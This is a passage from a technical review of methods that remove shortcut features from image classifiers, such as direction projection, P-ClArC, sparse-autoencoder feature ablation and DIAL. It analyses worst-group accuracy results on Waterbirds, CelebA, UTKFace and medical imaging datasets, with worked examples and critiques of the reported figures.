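Projecting out the inaccurate direction makes the classifier get all four groups wrong. It removes so much of the bird feature that the bird's weight changes sign, and the equivalent weights become (−0.16, 0.12). The estimated direction is 37 degrees from the true one, which is a realistic error. On the Waterbirds training set, an uncorrected difference of means adds 0.84 times the bird direction to the background direction, which would put the estimate 40 degrees off if the two directions were perpendicular and equally long.

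Smaller errors do less harm. In this example, the classifier gets all four groups right as long as the estimate leans less than about 34 degrees towards the bird. At 27 degrees, the waterbird on land scores 0.6 and the waterbird on water 0.2, both correct but close to the boundary. If the estimate leans 27 degrees the other way, they score 1.4 and 4.2 respectively. This leaves more of the background in place but strengthens the bird's contribution.

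An inaccurate projection also leaves some of the concept behind. Projecting out the direction (0.6, 0.8) leaves only 0.8·bird − 0.6·background, which still contains information about the background. One response is to keep estimating new directions and projecting them out until no linear classifier can detect the concept. Zaigrajew and colleagues decided against this in their benchmark, partly because it may substantially damage unrelated features. In the two-number example, a second projection would delete the one remaining quantity and all information about the bird.

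### Choosing a reference value

The reference value matters because the final layer's constant b was fitted to unsteered representations. Suppose a skin-lesion classifier gives positive scores to malignant lesions and treats a coloured patch as evidence of a benign one, with w·v = −2. The component along the patch direction averages 1 in images without a patch and 4 in images with one. Projection to zero raises the malignancy score by 2 for a typical image without a patch and by 8 for a typical image with one. The patch no longer affects the decision, but the classifier now produces more false alarms on images without a patch. Setting z = 1 avoids this because the typical image without a patch keeps its score, while the typical image with one goes up by 6.

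*Finding and Removing Clever Hans* illustrates this with a logistic regression on two-dimensional data, where an artefact in one class tilts the decision boundary. Moving every point along the artefact direction to the average of that class's clean examples makes the classifier ignore the artefact and restores the original boundary. The paper describes the output for clean samples as unchanged, but in general this is exactly true only for images whose component along v equals z. The output for other clean images changes by −(v·h − z)(w·v).

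Setting z to the average of the images that do have the artefact instead changes the prediction as if every image had it. In the lesion example, z = 4 would lower the malignancy score of a typical image without a patch by 6, and the classifier would miss cancers. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) explains that a method of this kind needs fine-tuning because the classifier would otherwise get the other class wrong.

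### Features that are only sometimes active

An SAE feature's strength is never negative, so switching the feature off affects only the images that activate it. If the SAE reconstructs the representation perfectly, the score changes by −fⱼ(h)(w·dⱼ), which is zero when the feature is inactive. Projection also affects images whose component is negative, as it did for the birds on land.

This selectivity means the engineer has to switch off the right features. Suppose an SAE represents the background in the earlier example with two features, one for water and one for land. Switching off water lowers the score of a landbird on water from 1 to −2, which corrects the prediction. The waterbird on land never activated the water feature, so its score stays at −1. To repair that group, the engineer has to switch off land. Joseph and colleagues' one-directional selection rule misses features like land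 when it is applied to water backgrounds. This may be one reason their stricter setting did little for the worst group on Waterbirds.

### When more layers follow

Most steering happens before the last layer, and the layers between the steered layer and the last one are nonlinear. For a small change, the gradient of the score replaces w, as in the sensitivity test that Pahde and colleagues examined, so the formula becomes −(v·h)(∇s·v). But removing a whole component is not a small change, and the gradient can vary between h and h′. The exact formula replaces ∇s·v with its average along the straight line from h to h′.

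Suppose a later layer adds 3·ReLU(b + 1) to the score, where b is the image's background value, and projection sets b to 0. For an image with b = 1, the term falls from 6 to 3, as the gradient predicts. For an image with b = −2, the term and its gradient are both zero, so the gradient predicts no change, but projection raises the term to 3. Steering can therefore change an image's label even when a sensitivity test on that image would show no reliance on the background.

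Later layers can also restore what an earlier intervention removed, if they compute the same information from other parts of the representation. Researchers have observed this in language models and call it the Hydra effect. Zaigrajew and colleagues avoid it by steering only the final representation. Gupta and colleagues project out the direction at every layer and every position in the image, after each of a layer's two main steps, so that no layer can add it back. Wang and Lu found that a cue's influence spreads beyond its original location in the image as it passes through the network, so the position of an intervention matters too.

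### Why an SAE changes the output by itself

Passing a representation h through an SAE can change the prediction even if nobody changes a feature, because the SAE doesn't reconstruct h exactly. If the final layer is linear with weights w, the score changes by −w·ε(h), where ε(h) is h minus its reconstruction. Even an error that is small compared with h can matter if it lies in a direction that the classifier weights heavily.

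Joseph and colleagues replaced activations in CLIP with an SAE's reconstruction of them and measured the change in cross-entropy, a loss that rises as the model gives less probability to the right answer. One SAE, trained on part of an early layer, reproduced 82% of the variance in the activations and raised the loss from 3.41 to 4.52. An SAE with a weaker sparsity penalty reproduced 98% and raised the loss only to 3.48, but it used about 1,480 active features per vector instead of 250.

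For another type of SAE, which keeps only the 64 strongest features, the loss was 6.762 both before and after reconstruction, even in layers where the SAE reproduced less than 70% of the variance. The unchanged loss is weak evidence that reconstruction was harmless. Guessing evenly among 1,000 classes gives a loss of 6.908, so the model was barely better than chance on this measure before reconstruction and had little performance to lose.

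An engineer can avoid the distortion by adding the error ε(h) back after decoding, so that only the chosen features change. But this also restores any part of the shortcut that the dictionary missed. Alternatively, the engineer can leave the error out and measure its effect separately. Sharma (2026), in *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders*, did this for a convolutional network that recognises 70 families of aircraft with 92.2% accuracy. Sharma ran each image with a chosen feature switched off, with a random feature switched off, and with the SAE in place but all its features intact. Comparing the first run with the last isolates the chosen feature's contribution.

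The SAE had 8,192 features and reproduced 99.8% of the variance. Sharma selected eight features with recognisable meanings, such as landing gear or the struts between a biplane's wings. Sharma tested each feature on the 50 image patches that activated it most, switching it off either at its strongest position or at all 49 positions in the image. Sharma concludes that the evidence for a prediction is often spread over several features and regions.

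*Beyond Interpretability* (2025) removed the most active SAE features from CLIP's representations and then had CLIP classify images by comparing them with captions. Accuracy dropped sharply on every dataset, and it also dropped when the researchers reversed the features' signs. Because the most active features make up much of the representation, these results show that the features matter together, but not that any one of them controls a particular concept.

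### How precisely single features steer CLIP

Joseph and colleagues tested individual features by amplifying them. They had CLIP compare each image with 5,000 words and turned the results into probabilities that add up to 1. They then set one feature to a fixed strength in every patch of the image and measured how the probabilities changed. Their steerability score squares the change for each word and, in effect, adds up the squares:

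S = Σ over words (change in probability)², averaged over images

If a feature moves nearly all the probability to a single word, S is close to 1. If it spreads the probability evenly over n words that had almost none before, each word adds (1/n)² to S, so S is about 1/n. The researchers called a feature steerable if S exceeded 0.10, which for an even spread means fewer than ten words. A feature can also exceed this threshold if it moves about a third of the probability to one word and scatters the rest.

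In CLIP's deeper layers, typically 10 to 15% of features were steerable. In the last layer, the researchers sampled 12,000 of the 49,152 features and found that 1,322 (11%) were steerable. About 100 of these were "perfectly" steerable, meaning they eventually moved all the probability to one concept. One feature did this for "dragon". Another, labelled "apache", spread the probability over words related to helicopters, such as "aircraft" and "rescue".

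Features and neurons passed the test at similar rates, so the features cover more of the vocabulary (11%, against 1% for neurons) because there are more of them.

A high score does not guarantee that a feature has a coherent meaning. A feature that pushed CLIP equally towards "carrot" and "organization" would score as well as one that pushed it towards two kinds of tree. A low score is also ambiguous, because the vocabulary may lack the right word. One feature did not consistently promote a single word, but the words it promoted most included "sand", "desert" and "beach", which suggests a clear concept that the vocabulary has no word for. Other features may score low because they work only in combination.

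The researchers also amplified features very strongly in this test, to strengths as high as 150, beyond which the probabilities stopped changing. CLIP rescales its final representation to a standard length, which probably explains the plateau. Once one feature dominates the representation, strengthening that feature further hardly changes the representation's direction. At a strength of 150, the original image has little influence on the output. Repairing a classifier usually requires switching a feature off instead, and the effect depends on how active the feature was to begin with. A feature that can make CLIP classify any picture as a dragon when amplified may be inactive in nearly every photograph, in which case switching it off would change almost nothing.

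## How much does removing a single direction help the worst group?

### Early work: Class Artifact Compensation

*Finding and Removing Clever Hans* presented an early version of the method in 2019. One variant of its framework, Class Artifact Compensation (ClArC), retrains the network, while another, P-ClArC, leaves the weights unchanged. P-ClArC is the projection to a clean average, along a direction estimated with a support vector machine. The researchers tested it on coloured digits, ImageNet photographs, skin lesions and faces. They did not measure worst-group accuracy, so their results mostly show whether the operation suppresses a cue.

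In the simplest test, 20% of the training images of one digit had a distinctive colour, so the network could learn to associate the colour with that digit. On coloured test images of every digit, the network did better with the colour direction removed than without the correction. Removing a random direction instead sharply reduced accuracy, even on uncoloured digits, so the improvement did not come from removing just any direction.

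The skin-lesion network was 82% accurate. The artefact was the coloured bandage that appears beside some harmless moles. To simulate a bandage, the researchers added its estimated direction to every image's representation at one layer. This lowered the average probability of the correct diagnosis from 0.97 to 0.30, and P-ClArC brought it back to 0.96. That recovery is weaker evidence than it looks, because the repair removes the same vector that the test adds. At the input layer, the estimated direction clearly didn't represent bandages, since adding it made the network less likely to diagnose a harmless mole. P-ClArC still raised the probability of the correct diagnosis from 0.38 to 0.83.

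The test on faces used unaltered photographs. A network classified people as male or female with 94.0% accuracy, relying partly on shirt collars, which were common among the men and rare among the women. Removing the collar direction at a late layer corrected 8.4% of the network's mistakes on men and made 0.4% of its correct answers wrong. For women, the figures were 3.1% and 0.9%. If the network was equally accurate for both, the removal corrected about five mistakes and caused about four for every 1,000 men, but corrected only about two and caused about eight for every 1,000 women. Overall accuracy fell. The researchers had estimated the direction from photographs of men only, and it also responded to visible ears. They give no separate figure for women wearing collars, whom the shortcut puts at a disadvantage.

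Projecting out a shortcut can make a network generalise better if the network has already learned the right feature but gives the shortcut more weight. In the two-number bird classifier, for example, projecting out the background corrected both minority groups. *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* is too pessimistic about such networks. It concludes that P-ClArC cannot improve generalisation, because the weights never adapt, and recommends the method as a fairer way to estimate how well a network performs without the artefact.

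Several later methods refine the operation, as Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues (2025) describe in *Ensuring Medical AI Safety*. Reactive P-ClArC edits only images that meet some condition, such as appearing to contain the artefact. LEACE calculates the smallest change to the representations that erases a concept. SpuFix removes only positive components along a spurious direction. *Seeing Through Circuits* (2026) uses a similar rule in vision transformers, to make them ignore misleading text laid over a photograph:

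h′ = h − α · max(0, c) · v

Here c is the size of a patch's component along the text direction v, and α sets how strongly the text is suppressed. Patches with a negative component stay as they are. The researchers vary α to measure how much suppressing the text lowers accuracy on clean images.

### Results for minority groups

Gupta and colleagues measured the effect on the worst group directly. They fine-tuned pretrained vision transformers on each dataset and compared two ways of projecting out their within-class bias vector. The "single layer" version estimates a direction at one layer, chosen on validation images, but removes it at every layer and position in the image. The full version uses a different direction for each layer and position.

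They tested both on Waterbirds, CelebA and UTKFace, a collection of about 20,000 face photographs in which the label is gender and the shortcut is age. The table gives worst-group accuracy in per cent, with average accuracy in brackets.

| Dataset | Class used to estimate the direction | No steering | One direction throughout | Separate directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | waterbirds | 62.5 (89.4) | 75.9 (92.3) | 78.2 (93.2) |
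| Waterbirds | landbirds | 62.5 (89.4) | 76.5 (94.1) | 84.0 (92.5) |
| CelebA | blond hair | 47.8 (94.9) | 64.8 (94.2) | 62.2 (93.5) |
| UTKFace | men | 74.3 (84.5) | 79.7 (88.2) | 51.0 (74.4) |
| UTKFace | women | 74.3 (84.5) | 76.5 (86.1) | 47.1 (79.2) |

The improvement on Waterbirds is large, and it doesn't seem to come from just predicting "waterbird" more often. Suppose the average counts each of the 5,794 test photographs once and waterbirds on land are the worst group both before and after. Under these assumptions, using separate directions estimated from waterbirds reduced errors from 612 to 395. Waterbirds on land account for 101 of the 217 fewer errors, and the other groups account for a net 116. A network that only predicted "waterbird" more often would have made more mistakes on landbirds, which make up 78% of the test set. If the test backgrounds had been as skewed as those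 in training, average accuracy would have risen less and might have fallen.

Directions estimated from landbirds did better than those estimated from waterbirds, by 5.8 points in the full version and 0.6 points in the other. This is consistent with the landbird estimate being less noisy. The 0.6-point difference is about four photographs and could easily be due to chance.

On CelebA, using separate directions raised the number of blond men classified correctly from 86 to 112 out of 180, but increased errors on the other groups. Average accuracy fell by 1.4 points on a test set of nearly 20,000 images, which is about 285 more errors. Since the network made 26 fewer errors on blond men, it must have made about 310 more on the other groups, or about twelve for each additional blond man classified correctly.

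On UTKFace, removing one direction raised worst-group accuracy by 2 to 5 points. Removing separate directions lowered it by 23 to 27 points, to about 50%.

### Why the same operation can help or harm

Gupta and colleagues don't explain the reversal on UTKFace. The explanation here is an inference from how the two versions work.

A transformer layer adds its output to the vector it receives, so a deletion carries over to later layers unless one of them restores what was removed. Removing the same direction at every layer eliminates one dimension of the representation, while removing a different direction at each layer can eliminate many. The damage then depends on how much each direction overlaps with the feature that encodes the label.

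Suppose every removed direction has a cosine of c with the label's direction, and the directions are otherwise unrelated. Each projection multiplies the label's component by 1 − c², so n projections leave (1 − c²)ⁿ of it. With c = 0.3, one projection leaves 91%, but twelve (one per layer in a common size of vision transformer) leave 32%. With c = 0.05, twelve leave 97%.

Waterbirds, with its pasted backgrounds, probably resembles the second case. The network may also represent water differently from layer to layer, so using a separate direction for each layer would remove more of the shortcut and little information about the bird. Age and gender are harder to separate because both affect the skin, the hair and the shape of the face. Signs of gender are also weaker in young children, so a classifier may need information about age to predict gender correctly. Removing age at every layer could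 then destroy information that the classifier legitimately uses.

Estimation error may add to the problem. The full version estimates a direction for every patch position, and in ordinary face photographs the same position may show a cheek in one image and a wall in another. An engineer could test both explanations by measuring how much the removed directions overlap with a gender direction, and by removing the same number of random directions. Gupta and colleagues report neither test.

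### How far the figures can be trusted

The method requires no retraining, but it requires group labels. Gupta and colleagues use the labels on training images to estimate the directions and those on validation images to choose the layer. An engineer must also choose the class that supplies the direction and the version of the method, which mattered a lot on UTKFace.

The 64.84% reported for CelebA with one direction doesn't match any whole number of correct answers among the 180 blond men in the test set, since 116 correct would give 64.44% and 117 would give 65.00%. It does match 118 correct out of the 182 blond men in the validation set, so the score may come from the images that Gupta and colleagues used to choose the layer. It could also be the accuracy of another group that had become the worst.

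The results also include MultiNLI, a language dataset, but its baseline figures (47.8% and 94.9%) are identical to CelebA's, probably because of a copying error. One steered result on MultiNLI has a worst-group accuracy of 77.67% and an average accuracy of 72.99%, which is impossible because the average cannot be lower than the worst group's accuracy. The improvement on MultiNLI therefore can't be estimated from these rows.

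For comparison, Gupta and colleagues quote earlier worst-group accuracies of 91.4% on Waterbirds and 88.9% on CelebA for Group DRO, a training method that gives more weight to the groups with the highest error. *Dual-Branch Cross-Projection Debiasing through Diffusion-based Disentanglement* (2026) lists 93.5% and 92.0% for a newer method that uses group labels, and 86.7% and 81.1% for Just Train Twice, which doesn't use them in training. The networks differ, so small gaps mean little, but on CelebA even Just Train Twice is 16 points ahead of the best steering result. *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail* describes a later method that finds directions without group labels and improved worst-group accuracy by up to 17.9 points on Waterbirds and 10.4 on CelebA.

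### P-ClArC on medical images

Pahde and colleagues tested P-ClArC on medical classifiers with shortcuts they had planted. They added a black circle, like the edge of a microscope's view, to 20% of the melanomas in a skin-lesion dataset. They also put a timestamp on 10% of the images showing disease in a gut endoscopy dataset, and brightened 10% of the chest X-rays that showed an enlarged heart.

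They report accuracy on a clean test set and on one where every image carries the artefact, but not for each group. Accuracy on the second set still approximates minority-group performance, because the planted artefact appeared in only one class during training, so marked images from the other classes belong to groups with no planted training examples. Before correction, a ResNet-50 classified 85% of non-melanoma lesions with a black circle as melanoma.

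The table gives accuracy in per cent before and after the correction. The last column gives the share of images with the artefact above which the correction raises overall accuracy, assuming the artefact is equally common in every class. If the correction gains G points on images with the artefact and loses L points on clean ones, this share is L/(L + G).

| Network | Images | Clean | Marked | Break-even share |
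|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | skin lesions | 85 → 42 | 25 → 58 | 57% |
| VGG16 | endoscopies | 97 → 78 | 67 → 88 | 48% |
| VGG16 | chest X-rays | 83 → 77 | 53 → 78 | 19% |
| ResNet-50 | skin lesions | 87 → 82 | 28 → 59 | 14% |
| ResNet-50 | endoscopies | 97 → 83 | 62 → 92 | 32% |
| ResNet-50 | chest X-rays | 81 → 72 | 44 → 76 | 22% |
| Vision transformer | skin lesions | 81 → 81 | 27 → 30 | – |
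| Vision transformer | endoscopies | 93 → 93 | 42 → 43 | – |
| Vision transformer | chest X-rays | 80 → 80 | 25 → 32 | – |

P-ClArC raised the convolutional networks' accuracy on images with a planted artefact by 21 to 33 points, but lowered it on clean images by 5 to 43 points. Fewer than 10% of the training images had the artefact. If it were equally rare in practice, the correction would lower overall accuracy for all six networks. The correction could still be worthwhile in a clinic where the artefact is common or causes especially dangerous errors.

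Pahde and colleagues attribute the losses partly to valid concepts that overlap with the artefact's direction, and partly to the network's inability to learn a replacement strategy. Neither explains why the corrected network was less accurate on clean images than on marked ones in five of the six convolutional cases. A loss of valid information should affect both kinds of image. A poorly chosen reference value could produce this pattern by shifting clean images to an unsuitable point along the direction.

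The vision transformers lost no accuracy on clean images but gained at most 7 points on marked ones. Fine-tuning them to rely less on the artefact direction helped just as little, which suggests that the estimated directions missed much of the artefact. P-ClArC also edits only one layer, whereas Gupta and colleagues edited every layer of their transformers.

The closest thing to a group result comes from a network that reads heart recordings instead of images. Pahde and colleagues added a burst of constant signal to half the training recordings of patients with left ventricular hypertrophy, a thickening of the heart wall. When they added the same burst to every test recording, the network wrongly diagnosed hypertrophy in 43% of the patients who didn't have it. P-ClArC reduced this to 2%, and the rate on clean recordings stayed at zero. Overall accuracy across 23 conditions rose only from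 94% to 96% on the recordings with the burst.

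## How much does switching off learned features help the worst group?

Switching off an SAE feature changes only the images that activate it, so it could help minority groups while harming other groups less than projection does. Reported gains for the worst group on Waterbirds range from 2 points to 48%. The classifiers and SAEs used in each study account for as much of this range as the method does.

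### Forerunners: attention heads and text classifiers

Before SAEs for images were common, researchers removed larger parts of a network. The final representation of CLIP's transformer is largely a sum of contributions from its attention heads, the components that move information between patches. In 2024, Yossi Gandelsman, Alexei Efros and Jacob Steinhardt matched heads to verbal descriptions and found some that respond to the location shown in a photograph. They removed those heads' contributions to make CLIP rely less on the backgrounds in Waterbirds. But ViT-B/32, the small version of CLIP used in many of the experiments below, has only 144 heads, so a head that responds to location probably carries other information too.

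*Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024) was the first to use interpretable features for this kind of repair, in a language model. It introduced SHIFT, in which a person reads descriptions of the SAE features that influence a text classifier and switches off those that seem irrelevant to the task. The person doesn't need to know the shortcut in advance. In the test, the classifier had to identify people's professions after training on data in which gender predicted profession perfectly. It was 63% accurate on unbiased data. SHIFT followed by fine-tuning raised this to 93%, about the same as a classifier trained on unbiased data.

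*SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios*, a later critique, attributes most of the improvement to ten of the 55 features that SHIFT removed from across the model. Those ten came from the SAE at the embedding, where each vector still represents a single token (a word or part of a word). In the critique's experiments, removing all 55 features gave a worst-group accuracy of 76%, and removing only those ten gave 72.3%. Switching off such features is close to deleting gendered words from the text. Image patches have no equivalent of the word "she", so SHIFT's success is weak evidence that the approach will work on photographs.

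### Zero-shot CLIP: small gains under a strict rule

Joseph and colleagues tested feature removal on CLIP without fine-tuning it. CLIP classified the images zero-shot, by comparing each image with one caption per label and choosing the closest caption. On CelebA, they reversed the usual task by making gender the label and blond hair the shortcut. The worst group was presumably still blond men.

They used two rules to choose which features to remove. Under the strict rule, they looked for the threshold with the best overall and worst-group accuracy on validation images. Under the relaxed rule, they prioritised accuracy on the worst group and allowed drops of up to 4 points on the other groups. They removed features from one layer at a time, trying all twelve layers and several SAEs. The table gives the best result for each dataset and rule, with percentages converted to numbers of test images.

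| Dataset and rule | Worst group | More correct in worst group | Net change in other groups | Best random removal, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA, strict | 77.8% → 81.1% | 6 of 180 | 0 to −2 of 540 | 0 |
| CelebA, relaxed | 77.8% → 86.7% | 16 of 180 | −2 of 540 | +2 |
| Waterbirds, strict | 22.4% → 24.6% | 14 of 642 | −4 of 5,152 | 0 |
| Waterbirds, relaxed | 22.4% → 36.6% | 91 of 642 | −18 of 5,152 | +1 |

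The conversion assumes that the same group was worst before and after. The CelebA scores differ by multiples of 1/720, which fits a test set with 180 images in each of four groups. The Waterbirds scores fit the full test set of 5,794 images.

The gain of six correct faces could be due to chance. McNemar's test gives a p-value of 0.03 if the removal corrected six faces and made no correct ones wrong, but 0.11 if it corrected eight and made two wrong. The result is also the best of 58 combinations of layer and SAE on the test images. However, none of the 58 scored below the original model on the worst group.

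The strict result on Waterbirds is less convincing. In 29 of 36 combinations, neither score changed, probably because no threshold had helped on the validation images. Of the other seven, five raised worst-group accuracy and two lowered it. The largest rise and the largest fall were both 14 images. The falls don't appear in the paper's main table because it combines the best overall accuracy and the best worst-group accuracy from different SAEs. For layer 2, it lists 71.95% overall and 24.61% for the worst group. But the SAE that reached 71.95% overall lowered worst-group accuracy to 21.65%, and the one that reached 24.61% for the worst group scored only 68.99% overall.

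The relaxed gains are too large to attribute to luck, and the other groups lost surprisingly little in total, though a gain in one group may have offset a loss in another. On CelebA, the best relaxed result also had a higher overall accuracy (94.7%) than any strict result, so the strict rule had excluded better thresholds. Even after the relaxed repair, CLIP misclassified nearly two thirds of the waterbirds on land.

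Removing random features hardly changed the scores, but this control is weak because only about 1% of the dictionary is active in a typical patch, so most randomly chosen features were probably off already. A stricter control would remove random features that are active. Joseph and colleagues also removed individual neurons chosen by the same two rules. This corrected at most two more faces in CelebA's worst group under the strict rule and five under the relaxed one, and it changed nothing on Waterbirds.

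The same method worked better against misleading text written on a photograph. Joseph and colleagues switched off 495 features in CLIP's last layer, about 1% of the dictionary. Accuracy on three sets of photographs with misleading text rose from 54% to 79%, from 66% to 72% and from 63% to 67%, while accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs fell by 0.7 points. They had found the features by comparing photographs with copies that differed only in the added text. In Waterbirds, by contrast, the images with water and those with land also contain different birds.

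### Fine-tuned classifiers: large gains from few labels

Ahsan and colleagues fine-tuned a ResNet-50 and an AlexNet (an older, shallower network) on Waterbirds and on ISIC, so the classifiers learned the shortcut from the biased datasets themselves. They then trained an SAE on each network's last representation before the final layer. They ranked the SAE features by correlation with the shortcut, using 25 to 200 labelled images per group, and set the top 1% to zero without changing the final layer.

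The table gives worst-group accuracy in per cent. The figure before each slash is for 25 labelled images per group, and the figure after it is for 200. The table also includes results for refitting only the last layer and for training on equally sized groups ("group subsampling"), two forms of retraining that use the same labels.

| Network and dataset | No repair | Features off | Last layer refitted | Group subsampling |
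|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ISIC | 33.5 | 74.9 / 74.8 | 20.6 / 73.0 | 27.7 / 58.1 |
| ResNet-50, Waterbirds | 67.9 | 83.3 / 83.6 | 78.4 / 83.4 | 59.0 / 76.2 |
| AlexNet, ISIC | 38.6 | 52.8 / 58.9 | 47.0 / 66.1 | 45.2 / 66.5 |
| AlexNet, Waterbirds | 20.2 | 41.2 / 50.3 | 58.4 / 57.0 | 53.1 / 72.1 |

The gain on ISIC is about 41 points, far more than the sampling error for a group of 100 test images. ResNet-50's average accuracy also rose, from 71.6% to 83.0%. Since the four test groups are the same size, this 11.4-point rise means the group scores rose by 45.6 points in total. If the same group was worst before and after, it accounts for 41.4 of those points, and the other three groups gained about 4 in total. On Waterbirds, with 200 labels per group, AlexNet's worst group gained 30 points, but the other three lost about 8 in total.

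These totals don't rule out a simple shift towards one label. ISIC's worst group consists of malignant lesions, so a network that predicts "malignant" more often will do better on it. If the original network predicted "benign" too often, such a shift could also raise the average on a balanced test set. Accuracy for each of the four groups would show whether this happened, but Ahsan and colleagues report only worst-group and average accuracy.

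ResNet-50 did almost as well with 25 labelled images per group as with 200, probably because ranking features requires much less data than fitting a classifier. With 100 labelled images in total, the random error in a correlation near zero is about 0.1, so a feature strongly correlated with the bandage is easy to identify. Refitting the last layer requires estimating about 2,000 weights per class from the same 100 images, and on ISIC it worsened results for the worst group.

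The method also worked with labels from only one class. With 25 labelled images of benign lesions with a bandage, 25 of benign lesions without one, and none of malignant lesions, ResNet-50 reached 74.3% on ISIC's worst group. Comparing images of the same class helps here for the same reason as it does with concept directions.

Switching off features can fall short, as it did with AlexNet. Refitting AlexNet's last layer, which leaves its representation unchanged, reached at most 58.4% on Waterbirds, and switching off features recovered most of what refitting achieved. Group subsampling, which normally updates the whole network, reached 72.1%. Part of AlexNet's problem therefore seems to be that its representation doesn't distinguish the birds well enough, which switching off features cannot improve.

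### What the 70% plateau means

Ahsan and colleagues also varied the share of features they switched off. Accuracy rose sharply at first, then stayed level until they had switched off more than 70% of the dictionary. They take this as a sign that the SAE separates the shortcut from the useful features, and say an engineer therefore doesn't need a separate validation set to tune the percentage.

The plateau has other possible explanations. An SAE with a strong sparsity penalty may have many features that are almost never active. If 9,000 of 10,000 features are nearly always zero, switching off 7,000 may remove very little from the representation. The features could also be redundant. Fine-tuning a network to distinguish two labels tends to push the two groups of images apart, and many features may reflect that one difference. The remaining 30% could then be enough to classify the bird, even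 if the other 70% also carried information about it.

To decide between these explanations, it would help to know what share of the total feature strength each percentage removes, and how accurate the classifier is after the same percentage of features is switched off at random. Ahsan and colleagues don't report the random test. If accuracy also held up after half the dictionary was switched off at random, we would learn little from the plateau about how well the SAE had separated the shortcut. The initial rise would still need an explanation, and ranking the features by correlation probably contributes to it.

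### DIAL: names instead of group labels

Yalavarthi, Ratha and Govindaraju (2026), in *Label-Free Mitigation of Spurious Correlations in VLMs Using Sparse Autoencoders*, replace group labels with verbal descriptions of the shortcut, such as "male" and "female". Their method, DIAL, works on the final image representations of CLIP and similar models. CLIP itself sorts the images by whether they match each description. DIAL then gives feature j a score for attribute a:

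S(j, a) = (mean strength in images with a − mean strength in the others) × cos(dⱼ, tₐ)

Here dⱼ is the feature's direction, tₐ is CLIP's representation of the description, and the cosine measures how closely the two align. Nearly all of the benefit comes from the mean difference. With ViT-L/14, a larger CLIP model, using it alone gave a worst-group accuracy of 68.9% on Waterbirds, compared with 50.3% for the cosine alone and 68.7% for both together.

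DIAL keeps the highest-scoring features for every value of the shortcut, so it covers land as well as water. It then uses their directions for a projection instead of setting their strengths to zero:

h′ = h − λQQᵀh

The columns of Q are perpendicular unit vectors that span the selected directions after some pruning, and λ sets how much of the part along those directions to remove (90% on Waterbirds). In the researchers' comparison, projection worked much better than zeroing. They suggest that projection also removes related features that the scoring missed, at the risk of damaging useful features that point in similar directions.

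DIAL edits only images it flags as suspicious. It computes a centre for each predicted label and flags an image if it lies closer to the other label's centre, or if its nearest neighbours mostly have the other label. With ViT-L/14 on Waterbirds, editing every image gave a worst-group accuracy of 51.6%, and editing only the flagged ones gave 69.2%. The flagging therefore helps a lot, perhaps because it already picks out many of the errors. Removing random features from the flagged images would show how much the choice of features adds, but Yalavarthi and colleagues don't report such a test.

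On CelebA, DIAL raised worst-group accuracy from 78.9% to 83.5% with ViT-B/32 and from 73.4% to 85.2% with ViT-L/14. With a medical version of CLIP, worst-group accuracy on ISIC rose from 42.2% to 68.4%, while average accuracy stayed near 70%. On a set of COVID-19 chest X-rays, worst-group accuracy rose from 44.8% to 48.3%, which is consistent with one more correct image in a group of 29.

The results on Waterbirds depended heavily on the network:

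| Network | Worst group before | Worst group after | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 31.9% | 68.7% | 83.7% → 82.6% |
| EVA02-E/14-plus | 37.9% | 56.7% | 77.0% → 76.8% |
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 41.4% | 52.8% | 68.5% → 71.9% |
| CLIP ViT-H/14 | 51.1% | 63.9% | 85.6% → 88.5% |
| SigLIP | 61.4% | 66.2% | 80.9% → 80.5% |

With ViT-B/32, DIAL did worse than Ideal Words (60.3%), an older method that leaves the images unchanged and averages each label's captions over different backgrounds. A variant called DIAL+, which looks for the shortcut without being given a description of it, reached 69.2% with ViT-L/14 but only 42.3% with ViT-B/32.

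### Editing features across layers

Several research groups now trace circuits, the chains of features or components through which a network reaches a prediction. *Seeing Through Circuits* traces connections between attention heads and other components, then steers only at components on the chosen paths. It applies this method to misleading text and easily confused classes, but not to minority groups.

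*"World Knowledge" in the Weights* (Chen, Li and Peng, 2026) tests a minority group, using cross-layer transcoders. These resemble SAEs but are trained to predict the output of a processing step inside the network, using features from that layer and all earlier ones, rather than to rebuild a representation. Their weights therefore also show how features in different layers are connected.

The classifier was a linear layer trained on the final representations of CLIP ViT-B/32. The researchers traced one circuit from training images with water and another from images with land. They treated features in both circuits as evidence about the bird and features in only one circuit as background. They then set the background features to their average values.

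Accuracy on waterbirds on land rose from 48% to 71%, while accuracy on landbirds on land fell from 98% to 95%. The same procedure with two kinds of SAE reached 53% and 56% on waterbirds on land. SpLiCE, a method in which a person removes concepts such as "bamboo" and "forest" from the last layer, reached 60%. Removing the same number of random features from among the most active ones lowered accuracy on waterbirds on land to 22% and raised accuracy on landbirds on land to 100%. This control is much more demanding than the one Joseph and colleagues used, and removing the chosen features clearly worked better than removing random ones.

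The selection rule could misclassify a bird feature as a background feature, because bird and background are correlated in the training images. For example, a feature for webbed feet could appear only in the water circuit. Comparing circuits within one class would reduce this risk.

Chen and colleagues report accuracy for only two of the four groups. They leave out landbirds on water, which would probably have suffered most if the edit had simply made the classifier favour "waterbird". If the groups were as frequent as in training, the 3-point loss on landbirds on land would lower average accuracy by 2.2 points, while the 23-point gain on waterbirds on land would raise it by only 0.3.

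The same three researchers and Mengmeng Ma also developed ViSAE, a set of tools for naming SAE features, tracing circuits and editing concepts. *Inside the Visual Mind* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) shows a waterbird on land that the model classified as a landbird with 54% confidence. After the features for "tree" and "rock" were set to zero, the model classified the bird as a waterbird with 89% confidence. Raising both features to 5 instead gave "landbird" with 94% confidence. The example shows that these features influence the decision, but the image was already close to the decision boundary. The edit also left a strong "water" feature unchanged, and removing only land features would do little for landbirds on water.

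The abstract of *Inside the Visual Mind* reports that ViSAE improves worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds by 48.2%, or 23.8% more than existing methods. If the 48.2% means percentage points, accuracy started at 51.8% or lower and at least nearly doubled. If it means a relative increase, a classifier that started at 48%, like the one Chen and colleagues used, would end at 71%, the same score their transcoders reached. How much ViSAE appears to improve on other methods therefore depends heavily on which meaning is correct.

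### Why the gains differ so much

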